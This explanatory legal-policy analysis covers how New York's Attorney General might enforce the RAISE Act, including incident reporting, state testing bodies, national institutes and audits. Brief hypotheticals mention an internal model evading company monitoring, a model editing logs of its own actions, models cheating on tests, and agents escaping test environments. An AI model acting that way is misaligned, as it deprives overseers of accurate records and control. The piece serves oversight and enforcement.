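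DIGIT's portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large developers have to register there by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The registration statement is mostly administrative, but parts of it will help an investigator. A company has to list every office it has in New York, which could help show that it developed or operated a model there. It also has to name three contacts responsible for receiving inquiries from DIGIT or any other government body, though the Act doesn't say they have to answer.

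Incident reports may be as short as a paragraph. Under the New York State Senate's text of the Act, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The company doesn't have to attach logs or identify the version of the model.

Even a paragraph from the company could be valuable in court. In a case about late reporting, the OAG has to prove that the event was a critical safety incident, and the company has already explained in its late report why it was one. If the company never filed a report, the OAG would need its own evidence about the event, and someone from DIGIT to confirm that no report arrived.

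The quarterly summaries cover the catastrophic risk from models that a company uses internally, which outsiders normally can't see. Under DIGIT's current deadline, summaries for the first three months of 2027 are due by 30 April, unless DIGIT and a company agree on a different schedule.

Suppose a company reports in one of these summaries that an internal model has repeatedly got around the company's monitoring, but states on its website that it has seen no sign of such behavior. A lawyer with both documents could start building a false-statement case before needing an evaluator. But a company that looks less closely at these risks will have less to include in its summaries.

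The public won't be able to make that comparison. New York's public records law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries, and DIGIT's annual reports, which begin in 2028, will contain only anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

### Whether the OAG will see the reports

DIGIT must consider sharing incident reports and risk summaries with the Attorney General, but it can decide not to. The Act suggests weighing factors such as the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. DIGIT may also consider trade secrets and national security. The Act sets no deadline for the decision and gives the Attorney General no way to challenge it.

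DIGIT therefore has to recognize which reports matter. In May 2027, for example, a developer might submit a four-sentence report about a model that edited the log of its own actions during training. The developer might call this a quirk of the scoring system and say it is reporting out of caution. An experienced evaluator would ask whether the security team relied on the same log, whether earlier versions had done this too, and whether the model's written reasoning mentioned being watched. A reviewer without that experience might accept the developer's explanation and close the file, and the OAG might never learn of the report.

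It can make sense to separate the agency that collects reports from the one that sues. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses, among other design choices, whether a regulator should run such a system. American pilots, for example, can report near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and they may be franker as a result.

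New York gets little of that benefit, because DIGIT has penalties of its own and any competent company lawyer will assume that a report could reach the Attorney General. Companies would probably be almost as candid if DIGIT forwarded every incident report on the day it arrived, and the Act doesn't seem to prevent DIGIT from agreeing to do so. The two offices have not announced such an agreement, although James joined Hochul and Gilman at the September news conference.

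The OAG could also ask the developers for their copies. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* shows that DIGIT must publish a list of registered companies, so the OAG will know whom to ask. It will also know that most of them should have sent quarterly summaries. A developer might object that the office has no reason to suspect it, but could hardly call it a burden to produce a few documents it has already written.

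### DIGIT's penalties and rules

After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can penalize a large developer $1,000 a day for not filing its registration statement or not correcting false information in it. At that rate, a company would owe $1 million after almost three years of noncompliance. DIGIT can also collect unpaid fees.

The ban on operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement is a much bigger threat, but the Act doesn't explain how DIGIT would enforce it. Infobae reported that a state spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against companies that failed to register. The OAG could probably ask a court for an order under section 63(12). DIGIT cannot penalize a developer for a skipped test, a late incident report or a false claim about catastrophic risk, so those cases depend on the OAG.

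DIGIT's power to add reporting requirements could help the OAG more than its penalties would. DIGIT could, for instance, require five facts about every test that a developer summarizes:

- how many attempts the model made;
- which version the company tested;
- whether the safeguards were on;
- how large the token budget was;
- when the company set its threshold.

A RAD data scientist could then do some basic checks without a subpoena, and a lawyer could treat a document that lacks one of the facts as incomplete, which is one of the easiest violations to prove. If developers object that the details are trade secrets, the Act already lets them redact those from what they publish. But to choose the right five facts, DIGIT would need advice from someone who has run these tests.

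### The Binghamton center

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). When she announced the plan in January, SUNY (2026) listed the center's funding as a $30 million gift from a group of donors and $25 million from the state. The lead donor, Tom Secunda, co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg LP. *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, from the New York Governor's Office, calls the state's share a "research capital investment", and capital money normally pays for buildings and equipment, not salaries.

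The center will have 80 researchers who test AI systems independently, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Most of them will presumably keep their university jobs and work for the center part-time. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) says the center will bring together experts from across the state, and that its interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's vice president for research. (CBS News calls Morrisett a co-chair.) If the center spent its whole $55 million evenly over ten years, it would have about $69,000 a year per researcher, which would also have to cover equipment.

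That would still be far more scientists than the OAG has. They will also have plenty of computing power from Empire AI, a university consortium with about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment. Hochul called Empire AI's newest machine the most powerful academic research computer in the country, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Expanding Access to Academic Research*.

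The researchers plan to study whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Morrisett gave the example of using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as specified, to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments. That work would be directly relevant to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but it is research into building better barriers, while the OAG would more often need someone to judge whether a company's tests were good enough. The launch accounts don't give a date for the center's first evaluation or mention tests for biological or chemical weapons.

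#### Can it demand access to a model?

The center apparently has no right to test a model, since the RAISE Act doesn't mention the center and gives no state body that right. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, and calls this a potential hole in the program.

Researchers should still be able to use a released model as any customer can. They would usually see it with its safeguards on and without its raw chain of thought, and the company might close their accounts if the tests looked like misuse. They would need an invitation to use an unreleased model.

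The center could be more useful for reading documents. Infobae reported that it will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, which are public. A computer scientist could identify promises that are too vague to check, or planned tests that are weaker than competitors'. If four of five developers promised to test at several token budgets, the OAG could cite that when arguing what "appropriate testing" means for the fifth.

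Confidential filings would be harder to share. DIGIT can send them to other "governmental entities" and must restrict access to the internal-use summaries. A Binghamton professor might qualify because she works for a state university. Columbia is private, so DIGIT would probably have to hire a Columbia researcher as a consultant before showing her the filings.

#### Could its findings be evidence?

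A written report from the center probably couldn't prove a case by itself, because it would generally be hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. The OAG would normally have to call the researcher who did the work, and the developer could cross-examine her. If her method was new, the developer could also ask for a *Frye* hearing.

A developer would no doubt suggest that a state laboratory had found what the state wanted. But an evaluator such as METR needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, so it has more to lose by criticizing them than the center does. The center would lose some of that advantage if it accepted large grants from AI companies or started relying on them for access.

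The center might help enforcement more by improving the tests than by testing particular models. The court accepted the DNA software in *Wakefield* mainly because of validation studies, and capability evaluations have nothing comparable. The center could run such studies, for example by hiding skills in small models and publishing how often outside teams found them. This would take years, and it would help developers defend their tests as well as help the OAG challenge them. Other laboratories would have to take part, because a test that the center invented and only the center used would face the same objection as the medical examiner's software did in *Williams*.

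### The British and American institutes

Two national bodies already do much of the testing that New York can't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the federal Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The table compares them with New York's two new bodies.

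| Body | Money | People | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | $10.4 million for the RAISE Act | A deputy director, existing department staff and planned hires | No right of access |
| Binghamton center | $55 million to set it up | About 80 researchers, probably part-time | Released models |
| AISI | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Some unreleased models, if the developer agrees |
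| CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Unclear | Some unreleased models, if the developer agrees |

AISI's budget is roughly eight times what New York has set aside for the RAISE Act. CAISI could catch up with AISI under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which StateScoop reports would authorize $100 million a year for it. But a coalition of state lawmakers opposes the draft because it would override state AI laws. The bill could therefore make CAISI much better at testing while leaving New York with much less to enforce.

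Both institutes can share anything they have published. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so an expert working for the OAG could use it too. AISI staff could explain how they choose token budgets or handle a model that cheats on tests, without discussing a particular company.

AISI's unpublished results about a named model would be harder to get. Developers give AISI access because they trust it with their secrets, and its agreements with them presumably limit what it can share. A New York subpoena has no force in Britain. A court could formally request evidence under the Hague Evidence Convention, but Britain refuses broad requests for documents before trial.

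CAISI's staff face stricter limits. Federal law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. As Commerce Department employees, they also need permission to testify about their work in most lawsuits between other parties, and a state court generally can't compel them to testify.

That permission now seems very unlikely. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national AI policy.

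The OAG might do better to ask the developer for a government laboratory's findings, including any criticism of a test, since this would not require the government's cooperation. If AISI tests a model before release and finds a serious weakness, it will presumably tell the company. The OAG could subpoena the company's copy of the findings, although a judge might protect classified or especially dangerous details. The OAG will also often know when to ask, because a large developer's transparency report has to describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

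If the federal government created an incident-reporting system, New York could benefit from that too. DIGIT can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to New York's and let developers follow those instead. Those developers would have to send DIGIT copies of their federal reports, and breaking the federal rules would also violate the RAISE Act.

### Help from other attorneys general

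California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is building an AI accountability program while investigating xAI over sexually explicit images, according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, EIN Presswire's one-sentence summary of a Reuters interview. It is not clear how many people the program will have or whether any will be technologists.

Even a small team in California could save New York a lot of work. Morrison Foerster says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. An analyst who studied a developer's framework for California Attorney General Rob Bonta would have done most of the same work for New York Attorney General Letitia James. The offices could also divide the hiring, with one recruiting a biologist and the other a security researcher. They would need to be careful about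 sharing confidential legal advice, because New York courts protect shared advice only when the parties are in litigation together or reasonably expect to be.

California also collects similar reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that developers confidentially submit critical safety incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to the state's emergency services agency. Developers have longer to report an incident there than in New York, so the California report may well be fuller. The OAG could ask a developer for both reports. If they differed on when staff learned of the incident, the OAG would have good reason to question the developer about it under oath.

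Attorneys general also have a joint AI task force, led by Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* lists three jobs for it: bring in experts to keep the offices informed, develop basic safeguards, and provide a forum for coordination. OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in the task force. Their engineers could teach state lawyers a lot about how models work, but the task force would be a poor place to discuss a case against OpenAI. The task force has not announced any testing staff.

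Other states may not have many experts to lend. In the November 2026 survey of state chief information officers, 75% named insufficient staffing as a major challenge. The survey also found that at least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI initiatives, but StateScoop reported that many of those officials lacked the money or authority to oversee the technology across government. The survey concerns governments' own use of AI, but the staffing shortage is still a reason to share experts. If the 43 attorneys general in the 23andMe settlement had split the cost of a $300,000 evaluator, each would have paid about $7,000.

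### Using another state's audit

New York does not require independent audits. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require them and make auditors get a state license, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits starting in 2028. California is setting up a system for independent audits of AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed it up in September 2026.

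Suppose an auditor working under the Illinois law reports in 2028 that a developer ran only 1,600 of the 2,000 tests it had promised. The OAG would first have to get the report from the developer, or from Illinois officials if their confidentiality rules allowed it. To question an auditor based in Illinois, the OAG would usually need an Illinois court to issue a matching subpoena.

The OAG would then have to connect the finding to New York law. That should be simple if the developer uses one framework for the whole country, because it would have made the same promise in New York that it broke in Illinois. But the lawyers would have to check which version of the framework was in force and whether the developer missed the tests after 1 January 2027.

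The audit report is hearsay too if the OAG offers it to prove that 400 tests were missing. The auditor could testify, and New York allows a recorded deposition in place of live testimony when a witness is outside the state. The company's reply to the audit might be even better evidence. If the company accepted the finding, the OAG could use the reply as an admission.

Often the simplest approach would be to use the audit to find the original records. The OAG could subpoena the logs for those tests and have a RAD data scientist count them. It might then never have to present the audit itself to a judge.

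The OAG could also use the report to show what the company knew. The report isn't hearsay when used this way, because it is offered to show that executives received the warning, not that the warning was right. If they then kept announcing that the company had followed its framework, they would find it very hard to claim good faith.

A favorable audit would help the developer in the same way. The developer's executives could say they relied on an independent professional, which would make their public statements look more reasonable. The OAG would have to ask what the auditor had checked. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without considering whether the tests were adequate, and the OAG would need its own evaluator to explain the difference.
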